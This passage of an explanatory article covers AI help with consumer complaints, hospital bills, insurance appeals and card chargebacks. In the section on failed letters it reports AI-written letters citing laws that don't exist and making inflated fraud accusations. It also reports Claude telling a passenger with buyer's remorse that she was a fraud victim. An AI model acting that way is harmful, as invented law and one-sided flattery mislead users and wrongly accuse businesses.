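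The effect on banks' real decisions could be much smaller. Participants saw only the complaint, while a bank's staff can also check account records, the contract and company policy. If the records show that the bank charged a fee twice, it hardly matters how well the customer describes it. Participants also weren't spending an employer's money. And they rated how likely a payment was, while most relief in the CFPB's data is non-monetary.

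The experiments are good evidence that better writing can influence a human reader, but they don't show how many more refunds it would produce. A stronger test would offer AI help to a random selection of real complainants and compare their results with everyone else's.

### Letters that fail

The consumer advocate Couch-Friedman reports nearly the opposite experience with complaints to travel companies. The AI-written letters she receives often read like aggressive legal briefs, and some cite laws that don't exist, though their bulleted lists of evidence make them look well researched at first glance. Nearly all end with inflated demands for compensation, accusations of fraud and a hard deadline. She says companies often ignore such letters and may blacklist the customer.

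One of Couch-Friedman's examples is a cruise passenger who bought a $25,000 ring on board and regretted it once she was home. The passenger gave Claude a photo, the appraisal and her account of what the sales staff had said. According to Couch-Friedman, Claude told the passenger that she had overpaid and was a victim of fraud, and advised her to dispute the card payment at once. Couch-Friedman attributes the answer partly to how the passenger framed the question. In her view, the passenger had buyer's remorse, which is not a reason to undo a sale.

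The problem was the assistant's advice, so better wording would not have helped the passenger. The assistant had only the passenger's side of the dispute, and it turned regret into an accusation. In Shin and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT only edited a complaint that someone had already decided to make, without changing the facts, adding legal claims or raising the demand.

The CFPB data probably include AI-written complaints of both kinds, and on average the AI-written complaints did better than others. This is some evidence that the failures Couch-Friedman describes are not typical, at least in finance. But a travel company can ignore a letter sent to it directly more easily than a bank can ignore one that comes through its regulator.

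Her list of faults is still useful to anyone checking a draft. Invented laws and exaggerated accusations are the most serious. Setting a deadline is less of a problem, since the FTC recommends including one.

### How companies may adapt

Shin and colleagues' data end in March 2024. They think it unlikely that companies were systematically using AI detectors at the time, but expect companies to adapt as AI-written complaints become common. They also warn that people take a message less seriously when they know AI wrote it. If companies discount AI-written complaints, and the finding about who uses AI is right, doing so would mostly hurt people who were already less likely to get relief.

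Good writing may also lose some of its value as more people have access to it. A company might once have taken a careful, professional letter as a sign that the customer was determined and might go to court, but now anyone can produce one in a minute.

Companies may also have AI read the complaints. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested three AI systems on CFPB complaints that language models had rewritten in 36 styles. The styles imitated people of different ages, places, education levels and social classes, and the models were told to preserve every fact. For each version, the systems chose no action, a non-monetary remedy or money.

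In the main test of 1,000 complaints, differences in the writer's apparent age, education or social class changed the share of complaints that received money by no more than 0.5 percentage points. The systems responded between 49 and 387 times as strongly to relevant facts, such as a documented bank error that had cost the customer money. Style still affected some individual cases. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, mostly for reasons unrelated to the writer's apparent background.

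Priest's results suggest that the presentation effect could be much smaller when a company agent decides. If so, an assistant would help more by finding the document that proves the bank's mistake than by improving the prose. But Priest did not compare consumers' original complaints with AI-polished versions, and none of the three systems was a bank's own.

A system that responds strongly to facts may also reward false claims. DoNotPay's invented internet outages could work well against a company agent that does not check them against the company's records. Even an assistant meant only to improve style can introduce errors. Two AI auditors compared a sample of Priest's rewrites with the originals. One found changes that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of the rewrites, and the other found them in 11.7%, so consumers need to check the facts even after a light edit.

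A company could also remove most differences in style before deciding on a complaint. When Priest had a language model rewrite every complaint in the same plain style, the education gap in one system's decisions shrank by 94% and the class gap by 87%, while the system remained about as sensitive to the facts. But the rewriting reversed two of the gaps in another system and did not make individual decisions more consistent.

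### Changes at the CFPB since 2025

The CFPB has weakened since the period Shin and colleagues studied. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that the Trump administration tried in 2025 to dismiss about 1,500 of the agency's 1,700 employees. A judge blocked the plan, but by May 2026 departures had reduced the staff to fewer than 1,200, and Congress had cut the agency's funding cap by nearly half. The administration's latest proposal would keep 556 employees, including 81 on the complaint-handling team.

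The basic process still works. Of the complaints the agency forwarded to companies in 2025, it sent 97% within a day, and companies answered more than 99% on time. But former employees quoted in the WTOP article say companies may feel less pressure to pay. The number of complaints more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, while monetary relief rose only 12%, to about $105 million. This gap is weak evidence that companies have changed their behaviour, because nearly all the additional complaints were about credit reporting, where companies hardly ever pay.

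Filing a complaint has also become harder. Since February 4, 2026, the form has carried a notice telling consumers not to complain about a credit report unless they have already disputed it with the credit reporting agency. NCLC's *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026) calls the statements that consumers must accept "onerous and legally dubious". Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* notes that an industry trade group had proposed a similar notice.

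The CFPB says language models and AI agents help "bad actors" flood the system with duplicate and spurious complaints. In 2025 companies returned about 469,800 complaints because they suspected fraud. One credit reporting agency made more than 90% of these returns, so the number largely reflects a single company's judgement. Companies returned another 63,200 because they believed an unauthorised third party was involved.

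Orrick's *CFPB announces changes to address ‘flaws’ in consumer complaint system* (2026) summarises further changes that the agency announced on June 24, 2026. Consumers who create an account must now verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and third parties must disclose their involvement. The CFPB also plans to check addresses and has given companies clearer definitions of the response labels. If these changes make companies' labels more consistent, later figures on relief may not be comparable with those that Shin and colleagues used.

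The new rules make it riskier for an assistant to submit a complaint by itself. The CFPB lists AI tools that may act as a person's agent among the reasons for the growth in complaints, and a company might treat a complaint submitted by an assistant as coming from an unauthorised third party. Consumers can reduce this risk by using the assistant only to draft the complaint, then checking and submitting it themselves.

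The CFPB stopped publishing consumers' complaint narratives on August 14, 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Ends Publication of Consumer Complaint Narratives and Data Visualizations* (2026). The agency argued that the narratives were one-sided and unverified, and could mislead consumers and damage companies' reputations. Jacobs (2026), a ProPublica data reporter who had often used the narratives in his investigations, defended them in *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers*, saying they had helped regulators and the public spot problems.

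The accounts the agency had already published remain available in its online reading room. Researchers could use them to extend Shin and colleagues' analysis to the summer of 2026 and see whether the advantage of AI-written complaints lasted. To study later complaints, they would need to get the text from the CFPB or the companies.

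## A hospital bill challenged with a chatbot

A US hospital bill can be thousands of times larger than the $60 charge in the earlier examples, and much harder to read. In October 2025 Matt Rosenberg, a New Yorker, described on social media how he used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to contest the bill for his brother-in-law's last hours.

The brother-in-law, who was 62, had a heart attack in June 2025 after a five-kilometre run. Staff at Community Memorial Hospital in Ventura, California, tried for four hours to save him. He had let his health insurance lapse while he looked for a cheaper policy, so the hospital sent the family the full bill of $195,628. His widow planned to pay it from his life insurance, but the family decided to check the documents first.

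Rosenberg's Business Insider essay, *I used Claude to negotiate $163,000 off a family member's hospital bill*, describes a reduction that left about $33,000 to pay. Moneywise's *New York man lost brother-in-law to a heart attack* reports that the hospital reissued the bill at $37,000, which may have been an offer it later lowered. Either way, the bill fell by more than 80%. Both accounts come from Rosenberg, though. Weissmann (2025), a journalist who covers health costs, wrote about the case in *I’m getting (cautiously) AI-curious* but had not verified it.

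### Checking the bill

The first bill grouped the charges into broad categories. When Rosenberg asked for an itemised version, the hospital sent a longer list with internal codes that no one outside its accounting department could understand. The family then demanded the standard CPT codes, which identify procedures the same way at every US hospital. According to Weissmann, Rosenberg said this took months.

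Patients can do this step without AI. Fortune (2024) advises them to ask for an itemised bill with billing codes, which federal law requires providers to share, and to look up each code online. An assistant makes the work much faster when the bill has dozens of lines.

Claude compared each code with the billing rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The brother-in-law was not on Medicare, but its rules and prices are public, so they can be used as a benchmark. Rosenberg said that with Claude's help he found more than $100,000 in charges that broke those rules, including procedures the hospital had billed twice. He then checked the findings with ChatGPT and did his own research.

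Double billing is easy to miss when a combined code covers several steps of a procedure and the hospital also charges for one of the steps separately. This is called unbundling. Here is an invented bill with three lines:

| Line | Hospital's charge | Medicare rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scan without dye, then with dye (combined code) | $4,000 | $400 |
| Scan without dye | $2,500 | Included in the line above |
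| Blood test | $300 | $20 |

The hospital bills the patient $6,800. The second line charges for a scan without dye, which the combined code already includes, so the patient asks the hospital to remove that line, leaving $4,300. The patient then points out that Medicare would pay $420 for the same care and offers to pay close to that. Correcting the error saves $2,500, and paying Medicare's price would save another $3,880.

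The second line may not be an error, because both charges could be right if the patient had another scan without dye later that day. The codes alone may not show whether that happened, so the patient also needs the medical record. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Uncover Hidden Medical Bill Discounts for Patients* (2026) reports that experts warn AI may misclassify charges.

Prices probably mattered a good deal in Rosenberg's case too. Removing $100,000 in improper charges would have left about $95,600, and the family paid roughly $63,000 less than that. Unless the improper charges came to far more than $100,000, much of the saving must have come from lower prices on the remaining charges.

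Medicare's rules apply to hospitals when they bill Medicare and don't generally limit what they may charge someone without insurance, so the "violations" were more a bargaining argument than a legal defence. Using the wrong Medicare price would weaken that argument. Moneywise recommends a free government tool that covers more than 10,000 services, but the tool lists physicians' fees, and Medicare pays hospitals for their own services under separate schedules.

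Rosenberg had Claude draft a letter that set out the alleged violations and threatened legal action, bad publicity and appearances before legislative committees. Like FairShake's arbitration claims, these threats made refusing more expensive. The letter also contained new facts about the bill, so better wording alone does not explain its success.

### How much Claude contributed

No one can know what the family would have paid without Claude. Hospitals rarely collect their full list prices, and Moneywise cites a 2015 study in which the 50 most expensive US hospitals charged up to ten times what Medicare allowed. Moneywise also puts the average cost of treating a heart attack at $18,970 to $23,173. Even the reduced bill was about 40% above the top of that range, though a failed four-hour resuscitation is not an average case.

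Other patients have won reductions without apparent help from AI. *Your Medical Bill Is Apparently Just a Suggestion* (Zachary, 2026) retells several cases from the Wall Street Journal. One mother took $400 off a $1,500 bill with a ten-minute phone call, a cut of 27%. Another patient had $9,000 removed and still owed $6,700, a cut of 57%. WYSU (2018) covered the case of Drew Calver, a Texas teacher billed about $109,000 for heart attack treatment. The hospital reduced his bill to $332 after national press coverage. An 83% cut is large, but it is within the range people achieved before chatbots.

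The hospital's reasons are unknown. It may have accepted that the bill was wrong, or given a discount that any persistent uninsured patient would have received, in which case a few phone calls might have worked as well. People are also more likely to post about a successful challenge than about a letter the hospital ignored, so famous cases are a poor guide to the usual result.

Claude probably helped most by making a difficult document readable for someone with no training in medical billing. That makes disputing a bill less of a hassle and can turn a vague complaint about the price into a list of specific charges. But Rosenberg also knew enough about money to question the bill and check Claude's answers. Weissmann advises using the chatbot "as an assistant, not a guru", checking every fact and treating its letter as a first draft.

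He also warns against uploading medical records, because US health-privacy law covers healthcare providers but not companies such as OpenAI. An assistant needs the codes, dates and prices to check for unbundling, but not the patient's name or account number.

### Formal routes for uninsured patients

Rosenberg negotiated directly with the hospital. People who are uninsured or choose to pay for care themselves can also use a federal process to dispute a bill that is well above the provider's good-faith estimate. Providers must give this estimate when a patient schedules care at least three business days ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Patient-Provider Dispute Resolution Process*. Patients can also request one. Someone who arrives in an ambulance would normally have no estimate, so Rosenberg's family probably couldn't have used this process.

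A patient can open a dispute within 120 days of receiving a provider's bill if it exceeds that provider's estimate by at least $400. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, set the fee at $25 in 2022. An independent reviewer decides what the patient owes.

The regulation, eCFR's *Requirements for the patient-provider dispute resolution process*, puts the burden of proof on the provider. For each charge above the estimate, the provider must show that the extra cost was for medically necessary care and arose from circumstances it could not have foreseen. If it can't, the patient pays the estimated price, or nothing for an item that was missing from the estimate. If it can justify a higher price for an item on the estimate, the patient pays the lower of the billed amount and the median that insurers pay for similar care in the area, but never less than the estimate.

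Suppose a clinic estimates $2,000 for a scan, then bills $2,600 for the scan and $500 for an item it had not listed. The bill is $1,100 over the estimate, so the patient can open a dispute. If the clinic can't justify either increase, the patient owes $2,000. While the dispute is pending, the clinic may not send the bill to a debt collector, threaten to do so or add late fees.

Because the provider has to prove its case, a persuasive letter matters less here than it did for Rosenberg. An assistant can help most by noticing that the bill is over the threshold and making sure the patient files on time with copies of the bill and the estimate.

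Hospital financial assistance, also called charity care, can save a patient more than correcting the bill. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires nonprofit hospitals to have a written policy on free or discounted care. Eligibility usually depends on income, and a patient who qualifies doesn't have to find a billing error. An AI assistant can find the policy, check the patient's income against it and help fill in the application.

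Some patients who might qualify for charity care never apply. KFF Health News reported that Ballad Health, a hospital system, sued a patient in 2018 for $11,590 over two unpaid bills. An executive said the hospital had tried to contact her about payment and charity care. She had no permanent address or reliable phone at the time, and said she never received the messages. By May 2023, interest had added $2,716 to the court judgment.

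### Appeals against insurers

People with insurance have a different problem when the insurer refuses to pay. The insurer may deny a claim after treatment or deny prior authorisation, which is its approval before treatment. The patient or doctor can appeal to the insurer and, in some cases, then request an external review, in which an independent reviewer makes a decision that binds the insurer.

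The most recent national figures come from the health-policy organisation KFF, whose *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans that people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. Insurers denied about 85 million claims for care within their networks in 2024, and patients appealed about 263,000 of them, or roughly one in 320.

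KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest data on prior authorisation, covering the largest insurers in 2025. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) shows how often patients appealed in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare.

| Type of denial | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
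|---|---|---|
| Marketplace claims, 2024 | Under 1% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7%, fully or partly |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2025 | Not available | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care prior authorisation, 2025 | Not available | 47% |
| Marketplace prior authorisation, 2025 | Not available | 43% |

Medicaid is the public programme for people with low incomes. The two Medicare Advantage figures don't prove that appeals became less successful, because the 2025 figure covers only large insurers and non-urgent requests, and insurers may have counted partial successes differently.

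These success rates would probably fall if many more people appealed, because patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Still, KFF notes that some of the original requests may have lacked the required documents. An assistant can help by comparing the insurer's stated reason for the denial with the medical file and listing what is missing.

The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* suggests appeals are much more common than the marketplace data indicate. In its 2025 survey of 4,589 privately insured adults, 21% said they or a family member had received a denial in the past year, and about half of them challenged it. The survey counts people rather than claims, and people may forget small denials or describe an informal phone call as a challenge. Of those who challenged a claim denial, 33% said the insurer reduced or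 cancelled what they owed, which is close to the marketplace success rate.

Many of the people who didn't appeal thought it would make no difference, doubted they had the right to, or didn't know whom to contact. An assistant could quickly correct the first two beliefs and tell people whom to contact.

External review is even rarer. KFF counted at least 5,881 external appeals in 2024, about 4% of the cases in which a marketplace insurer had rejected the first appeal. Many people don't know the option exists, and federal rules restrict it to disputes about medical necessity, according to the Commonwealth Fund. Only 5% of the denial reasons marketplace insurers reported concerned medical necessity. An assistant that recommends external review for every denial would often send patients to a reviewer who can't take the case.

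Several AI tools now write insurance appeals, including Claimable and one by Holden Karau, a technology worker. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) describes how such a tool can use earlier decisions. If an insurer demands an X-ray before it will pay for an MRI scan, and a California regulator has previously overturned a similar demand, the tool can reuse the regulator's reasoning in the new appeal. A patient working alone would be unlikely to find that decision.

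Weissmann gives no success rate for Claimable or Karau's tool. A rate would be hard to interpret without knowing which denials users appealed. A 70% rate, for example, would be about twice the usual rate for marketplace claims but below the 2024 average for Medicare Advantage.

### AI at hospitals and insurers

Insurers and hospitals use AI too. In January 2026, Medicare began a trial in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments, such as electrical nerve stimulator implants. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients have called the trial "horrendous" and full of red tape.

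Insurers may find appeals harder to automate. Claimable's founder told a podcast that a qualified person has to read them, and that insurers' old computer systems would make it hard to add AI to the process. His company sells appeals, so he has an interest in saying this. But Weissmann cites STAT News reporting that an insurer's finance chief admitted insurers were behind hospitals in using AI and promised to catch up.

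Hospitals use AI to search medical records for diagnoses to add to a bill. An extra diagnosis can move a patient into a more complex category that the insurer pays more for. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices*, reports an analysis by the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers. The share of hospital stays billed as medically complex rose from 37% at the start of 2023 to 40% at the end of 2025. The association estimated that the increase cost its members' plans $942 million over two years, and it found no matching change in the care patients received.

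The association has an interest in blaming hospitals. The rise in complex cases doesn't show how much of the extra coding was wrong, because some of the added diagnoses may be real conditions that doctors had previously left off the bill. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that companies that make the billing tools blame the billing system rather than AI.

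A doubtful diagnosis is harder for patients to catch than a duplicate charge. An assistant can find overlapping codes from the bill alone, but it needs the doctor's notes and test results to question a diagnosis. The patient may also need a doctor to confirm that the hospital got it wrong.

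## Card chargebacks

Rosenberg had to persuade the hospital that sent the bill. Someone who paid by card can instead ask the card issuer to reverse the payment, so the seller doesn't decide alone whether to return the money.

The law sets out what the card issuer owes the cardholder, while the rules of card networks such as Visa and Mastercard set out what the issuer and the merchant's bank, called the acquirer, owe each other. A cardholder can miss the deadline under one set of rules and still be in time under the other.

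Suppose an American orders a $240 jacket online on March 2 and pays with a Visa credit card. The shop promises delivery by March 16. On March 20 the buyer emails the shop to say the jacket hasn't arrived, and gets no answer. On March 31 the card issuer sends the statement showing the charge.

### The cardholder's notice

Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, the US regulation on disputed credit-card charges, a charge is a "billing error" if the goods don't arrive as agreed, including when they arrive late or at the wrong place. The issuer must receive the buyer's written notice within 60 days after it sent the first statement showing the charge, which for the jacket means by May 30.

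The notice must identify the account and, as far as possible, give the type, date and amount of the error and explain why the buyer believes it is an error. The buyer doesn't have to prove anything yet. The buyer must send the notice to the issuer's address for billing errors or through an electronic channel that the issuer says it accepts. A phone call may start a chargeback, but it doesn't secure the legal rights that come with a written notice.

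The law doesn't require the buyer to contact the shop first about missing goods, but Visa's rules may. *Services Not Provided or Merchandise Not Received 13.1*, the software vendor Quavo's copy of the relevant rule, lists what the issuer must certify where applicable, including that the cardholder tried to resolve the matter. The March 20 email would be evidence of that attempt.

Visa's deadline is also later. The issuer has until July 14 to file, which is 120 days after the last date on which the buyer expected the jacket. If the shop gave no delivery date, the issuer must wait 15 days after the purchase before filing. A buyer who misses the legal deadline of May 30 may therefore still get a chargeback in June, but only because the network allows it and the bank is willing to file.

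### The issuer's check and the reason code

Suppose the written notice arrives on April 10. The issuer has 30 days to acknowledge it and two complete billing cycles, but no more than 90 days, to resolve the dispute. If the cycles end on the last day of each month, the issuer must finish by June 30.

The burden of proof at this stage favours the buyer, who could hardly prove that a parcel didn't come. The issuer may reject the claim only if a reasonable investigation shows that the shop delivered, mailed or sent the jacket as agreed. The word "sent" weakens this protection, because a carrier's receipt might satisfy the law even if the parcel later went missing.

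The issuer may ask the buyer for more information, such as a signed statement. It can't reject a claim just because the buyer didn't comply with one request, but it may be justified in closing the investigation if it has no other information. An assistant that files the notice but misses the issuer's follow-up message could lose a valid claim.

The issuer can also refund the buyer without investigating. Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback in 2025* puts a financial institution's cost of processing one dispute at $9.08 to $10.32, so investigating an $8 charge costs more than refunding it. It also multiplies that cost by 261 million chargebacks a year and wrongly gives the total as "trillions of dollars"; the correct total is about $2.5 billion.

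To reclaim the $240 from the shop, the issuer files the chargeback under a reason code, which Visa calls a condition. The code determines what the shop has to prove. Visa's guidelines for merchants (2024) list condition 13.1 for goods the buyer didn't receive, 13.3 for goods that are defective or not as described, and 10.4 for online purchases the cardholder denies making. The missing jacket belongs under 13.1.

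### Who holds the money during the dispute

While the issuer investigates, the buyer may withhold the $240 and any related interest. The issuer may not try to collect the money, report it as delinquent or close the account solely because the buyer disputed the charge in good faith. It may deduct the amount from the buyer's available credit. A provisional credit, which returns the money to the account until the issuer decides, is optional for credit cards.

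A chargeback takes the merchant's money on the first day, months before anyone decides who was at fault, according to *Chargebacks Explained*, a software developer's guide (Holloran, 2026).

In *Why a dispute costs $229 on a $129 pair of shoes*, Ross (2026), a payments engineer, adds up the costs to a merchant who can't prove delivery: the refunded $129, $11 for shipping, a $3.87 card fee, $70 for the shoes and a $15 dispute fee. That total includes the $129 refund but not the $129 the customer originally paid. The merchant is $99.87 worse off than if nobody had ordered the shoes, or $144 worse off than if the sale had gone through. This is still a heavy loss on one order, and a merchant with many disputes may also pay higher fees.

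### Representment

The shop can accept the chargeback or contest it. To contest it, which is called representment, the shop sends evidence that the charge was valid, and the acquirer passes it to the issuer. *Stop BFCM chargebacks before they ship*, a guide from Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services, says Visa gives the acquirer 30 days. The shop gets less time because its payment provider needs some of it. One provider, Adyen, allows 9 or 18 days.

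The burden of proof is now on the shop. Ross writes that a merchant without proof of delivery loses a dispute over missing goods whether or not the customer is telling the truth. The shop gets the $240 back only if it wins, and it pays the dispute fee regardless of the outcome.

Suppose the shop submits a tracking record showing delivery on March 14. If the parcel went to a different address from the one on the order confirmation, the buyer can respond with that confirmation. If the issuer accepts the shop's evidence, the buyer owes the $240 again. The issuer must explain its decision in writing and, on request, supply copies of the documents that show the debt. An assistant should ask for those copies and compare the address, date and item with the order.

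Repeating the claim is unlikely to help, because an issuer that has followed the procedure properly has no general duty to investigate substantially the same error again. The buyer therefore needs to include the best evidence the first time.

### Arbitration by the card network

If the issuer still sides with the buyer after representment, it can start pre-arbitration, a last exchange between the two banks. According to Chargeflow, the issuer has 30 days to file and the other bank has 30 days to respond. If they still disagree, the issuer has 10 days to ask Visa for a ruling. The losing side normally pays Visa's $600 fee.

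The fee discourages arbitration over a jacket. A side that gives up loses $240, while a side that arbitrates and fails loses $840. Let q be its chance of winning. Arbitration is worthwhile only if

q × $240 > (1 − q) × $600

which requires q to be above about 71%. In FairShake's cases the fees put pressure on the company, but here the fee deters whichever side has the weaker evidence.

The buyer takes no part in the ruling and may have an answer long before it. If the issuer files the chargeback on April 15 and the banks use all the time allowed, the request for a ruling may not reach Visa until July 24. The issuer's legal deadline for answering the buyer is June 30. If it credits the buyer by then, it can't take the credit back even if evidence of delivery turns up later. The issuer could then lose in arbitration and bear the $240 itself. The main exception is that the issuer may reverse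 its credit if the shop also refunds the buyer.

### Debit cards, faulty goods and Section 75

The buyer's legal position depends on the kind of card and on what went wrong:

| What goes wrong | Visa condition | US law for credit cards | US law for debit cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jacket never arrives | 13.1 | Billing error | Generally no right |
| The buyer accepts the jacket, but it is faulty | 13.3 | Claim against the issuer, with extra conditions | Generally no right |
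| A thief orders the jacket online with the card number | 10.4 | Billing error; the cardholder owes nothing | Error; the bank must prove that the payment was authorised |

*Credit and Debit Card Issuers’ Obligations when Consumers Dispute Transactions with Merchants*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication for banks *Consumer Compliance Outlook*, explains the gap in the last column. Federal debit-card law covers errors in the payment itself, such as a double charge, but generally not problems with what the consumer bought. Someone who paid for the missing jacket by debit card must rely on the network's rules or state law.

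When the debit rules apply, the bank must accept notice of an error by phone, though it may ask for written confirmation. It has 10 business days to investigate (Benton, 2025, *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*). If it needs longer, it generally has to credit the account provisionally, and can then take up to 45 days, or 90 for a point-of-sale debit purchase. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* reports that examiners have seen banks give the provisional credit late or not at all.

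Complaints about quality are harder even with a credit card. If the buyer accepts the jacket and the zip breaks, the charge is not a billing error. The buyer can still raise against the issuer any claim that would succeed against the shop, apart from personal-injury and similar claims. But the CFPB's rules set four conditions:

- The buyer has tried in good faith to settle with the shop.
- The purchase cost more than $50.
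- The purchase took place in the buyer's home state or within 100 miles of the buyer's address.
- The buyer has not yet paid off the charge.

The last condition also limits the amount. If the buyer has paid all but $100 of the price when they first complain to the shop or the issuer, the claim can't exceed $100. A buyer who pays the card bill before complaining may lose this right. The distance condition is a problem for online shopping, because state law decides where an internet purchase took place. The distance and $50 conditions don't apply in some cases, for example if the issuer owns the shop.

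British buyers have a broader right under Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which makes a credit-card issuer liable together with the seller when the seller breaks the contract or misrepresents the goods. The item must cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The right covers missing and faulty goods, even if the buyer paid only part of the price by card or has already paid off the card. The buyer doesn't have to pursue the seller first, and generally has six years to sue, or five in Scotland.

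Section 75 doesn't apply to debit cards, and buying through a marketplace can break the link it requires between the buyer, the seller and the card issuer. In those cases, a chargeback may still be possible under the card network's rules. If the bank refuses, the buyer can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

An assistant needs to ask about the country, the type of card and the fault before it drafts anything. Otherwise, an American might cite Section 75, which doesn't apply in the US, or a British buyer might ask only for a chargeback and accept a refusal when a Section 75 claim would have succeeded.

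### What wins

The buyer's best evidence in the jacket dispute is the order confirmation, which shows the address and the promised date, and the unanswered email of March 20. A bank employee can check both in a minute. An assistant can find them in the buyer's inbox, put them in date order and match them to the correct ground for the dispute.

A buyer can lose a valid claim by choosing the wrong ground for the dispute. Condition 10.4, which covers fraud, means that the cardholder did not make the purchase. This buyer did make it, so a fraud report would be false even though the shop took the money and sent nothing. It would also let the shop win without showing that it had delivered anything.

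Under Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 rule, a merchant can answer this kind of fraud claim with earlier purchases that the cardholder never reported as fraud, if enough details match the disputed purchase. If the buyer had ordered from the same shop last year with the same login and device, the shop could use those orders to show that the buyer probably made the new one too. The earlier orders don't show whether the jacket arrived, and the rule doesn't apply to disputes under condition 13.1.

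For disputes processed from October 24, 2026, the rule allows the earlier purchases to come from more than one merchant, according to *Visa Chargeback Reason Code 10.4*, a guide by the payments company RapidCents. An acquirer can use only purchases that it processed itself. The same change made one kind of match harder, because a device's ID and its "fingerprint", a profile of its technical features, no longer count as two separate details.

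The rule protects merchants from false claims, but it can also hurt honest cardholders. A teenager who orders something on a parent's computer leaves the same traces as the parent. Matching traces show that the order came from a familiar device or account, but they only suggest who placed it.

It is hard to establish how often cardholders win. Card networks and issuers are best placed to know, but Chargebacks911's *2026 Chargeback Field Report* (2026) calls the public data on chargebacks "remarkably limited". Many of the companies that publish figures, including Chargebacks911, sell dispute services to merchants. Their clients are not typical merchants, and the companies can attract business by reporting high success rates.

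According to RapidCents, Visa says that Order Insight, a service it sells that shares purchase details before a dispute goes ahead, helps merchants avert 40% to 45% of confirmed cases in which cardholders wrongly disputed their own purchases. The figure excludes cases in which the cardholder was right, so it doesn't measure how often the buyer of a missing jacket gets a refund.

### The quarrel over friendly fraud

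Americans filed 158 million card disputes in 2025, 29% more than in 2021, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek article cited in *Bloomberg calls chargebacks "friendly fraud"* (Toohey, 2026). *Amanda Mull on “friendly fraud” and increased credit card chargebacks* (Cultrface) quotes the article's source, the firm Juniper Research, and adds that disputes grew much faster than card transactions.

Other counts are hard to reconcile with this one. Visa processed about 106 million disputes worldwide in 2025, according to RapidCents. Juniper's figure includes other networks, and may include complaints that banks or merchants settled before they reached a network. Both Juniper and another research firm, Datos Insights, show disputes rising, but by different amounts. Juniper's figures show a 46% increase worldwide in four years. The Datos Insights figures, cited by CardRates, more than double in three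 years, from 119 million in 2022 to over 260 million in 2025.

Merchants blame much of the rise on friendly fraud, in which a cardholder disputes a valid charge, by mistake or on purpose. *Merchants Are Bleeding Cash From Rising ‘Friendly Fraud’ by Customers* (Funk, 2026) describes cardholders who often get a refund and keep the goods. There is some evidence of deliberate abuse. In a report published by Visa, 10% to 16% of consumers admitted to disputing purchases they had made. *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a survey in which false claims made up 4.5% of the money lost to fraud, about twice their share a year earlier.

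Consumers who objected to the Bloomberg article said that a chargeback is often the only thing that works. In the Reddit comments that Toohey collected, people argued that a shop's failure to respond is a valid reason to go to the bank. Mastercard partly agrees, saying in an article about its dispute tools that consumers often struggle to get through on merchants' busy phone lines, while banks have made it easier to talk to a person. The difficulty of reaching a merchant is another hassle cost, but a chargeback shifts the cost to the merchant. A shop that saves money by making refunds difficult may lose the sale and also have to pay a dispute fee.

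Mastercard's *Chargebacks*, based on a survey of 300 executives at large merchants and issuers, says that in 75% of disputes, consumers go to the card issuer without trying the merchant first.

The size of the friendly fraud problem depends on how it is defined. One Mastercard page defines it as a cardholder "knowingly" disputing a legitimate purchase. Another also includes people who don't recognise the charge, which is a large group. In a Visa survey cited by RapidCents, 35% of cardholders said they had mistaken a legitimate transaction for fraud.

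Published estimates of friendly fraud's share of chargebacks therefore vary widely. The report on Visa's website projected 30.6 million cases of first-party fraud, another name for friendly fraud, worldwide in 2025, or about 12% of Mastercard's 261 million chargebacks. In a press release on FF News, a vendor cites Visa as saying that "fraud and misuse" make up 75% of chargebacks, but that phrase can include stolen cards, where the cardholder is the victim. Michael Greenwood of Juniper Research, whom Toohey cites, considers outright theft a small part of the increase. He gives more weight to confusion over merchants' names, forgotten subscriptions, and shoppers' growing willingness to dispute charges they know are real.

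Some cases don't fit either side's account. One commenter's sofa arrived damaged, the shop replaced it with a mismatched one, and the problem went unresolved for a year. The buyer told the card company that they would not pay for the sofa but that the shop could have it back. The shop failed to act before the deadline for its claim passed a year later, so the buyer kept the sofa for free. The complaint was valid when the buyer made it, and the buyer had offered to return the sofa, though Toohey presents the case as real friendly fraud.

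AI assistants could reduce mistaken disputes. Before drafting a dispute, an assistant can search the buyer's email for a receipt with the same amount and date as the charge, and may find that an unfamiliar company name belongs to the buyer's gym. But assistants can also make deliberately false claims quicker to write, and image generators can produce fake evidence for them.

### AI-written rebuttals

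Merchants have automated representment too. PYMNTS's *Maverick Payments Integrates Findustry AI Agent to Automate Chargeback Rebuttals* (2026) describes an AI agent that collects evidence from the merchant's systems, works out what the card network requires for the dispute's reason code, then writes and submits the rebuttal. Shopify, which runs the software behind many online shops, offers a similar tool that builds a merchant's case from order data, according to Shopifreaks' *Shopify updates dispute evidence form with AI tools* (2025).

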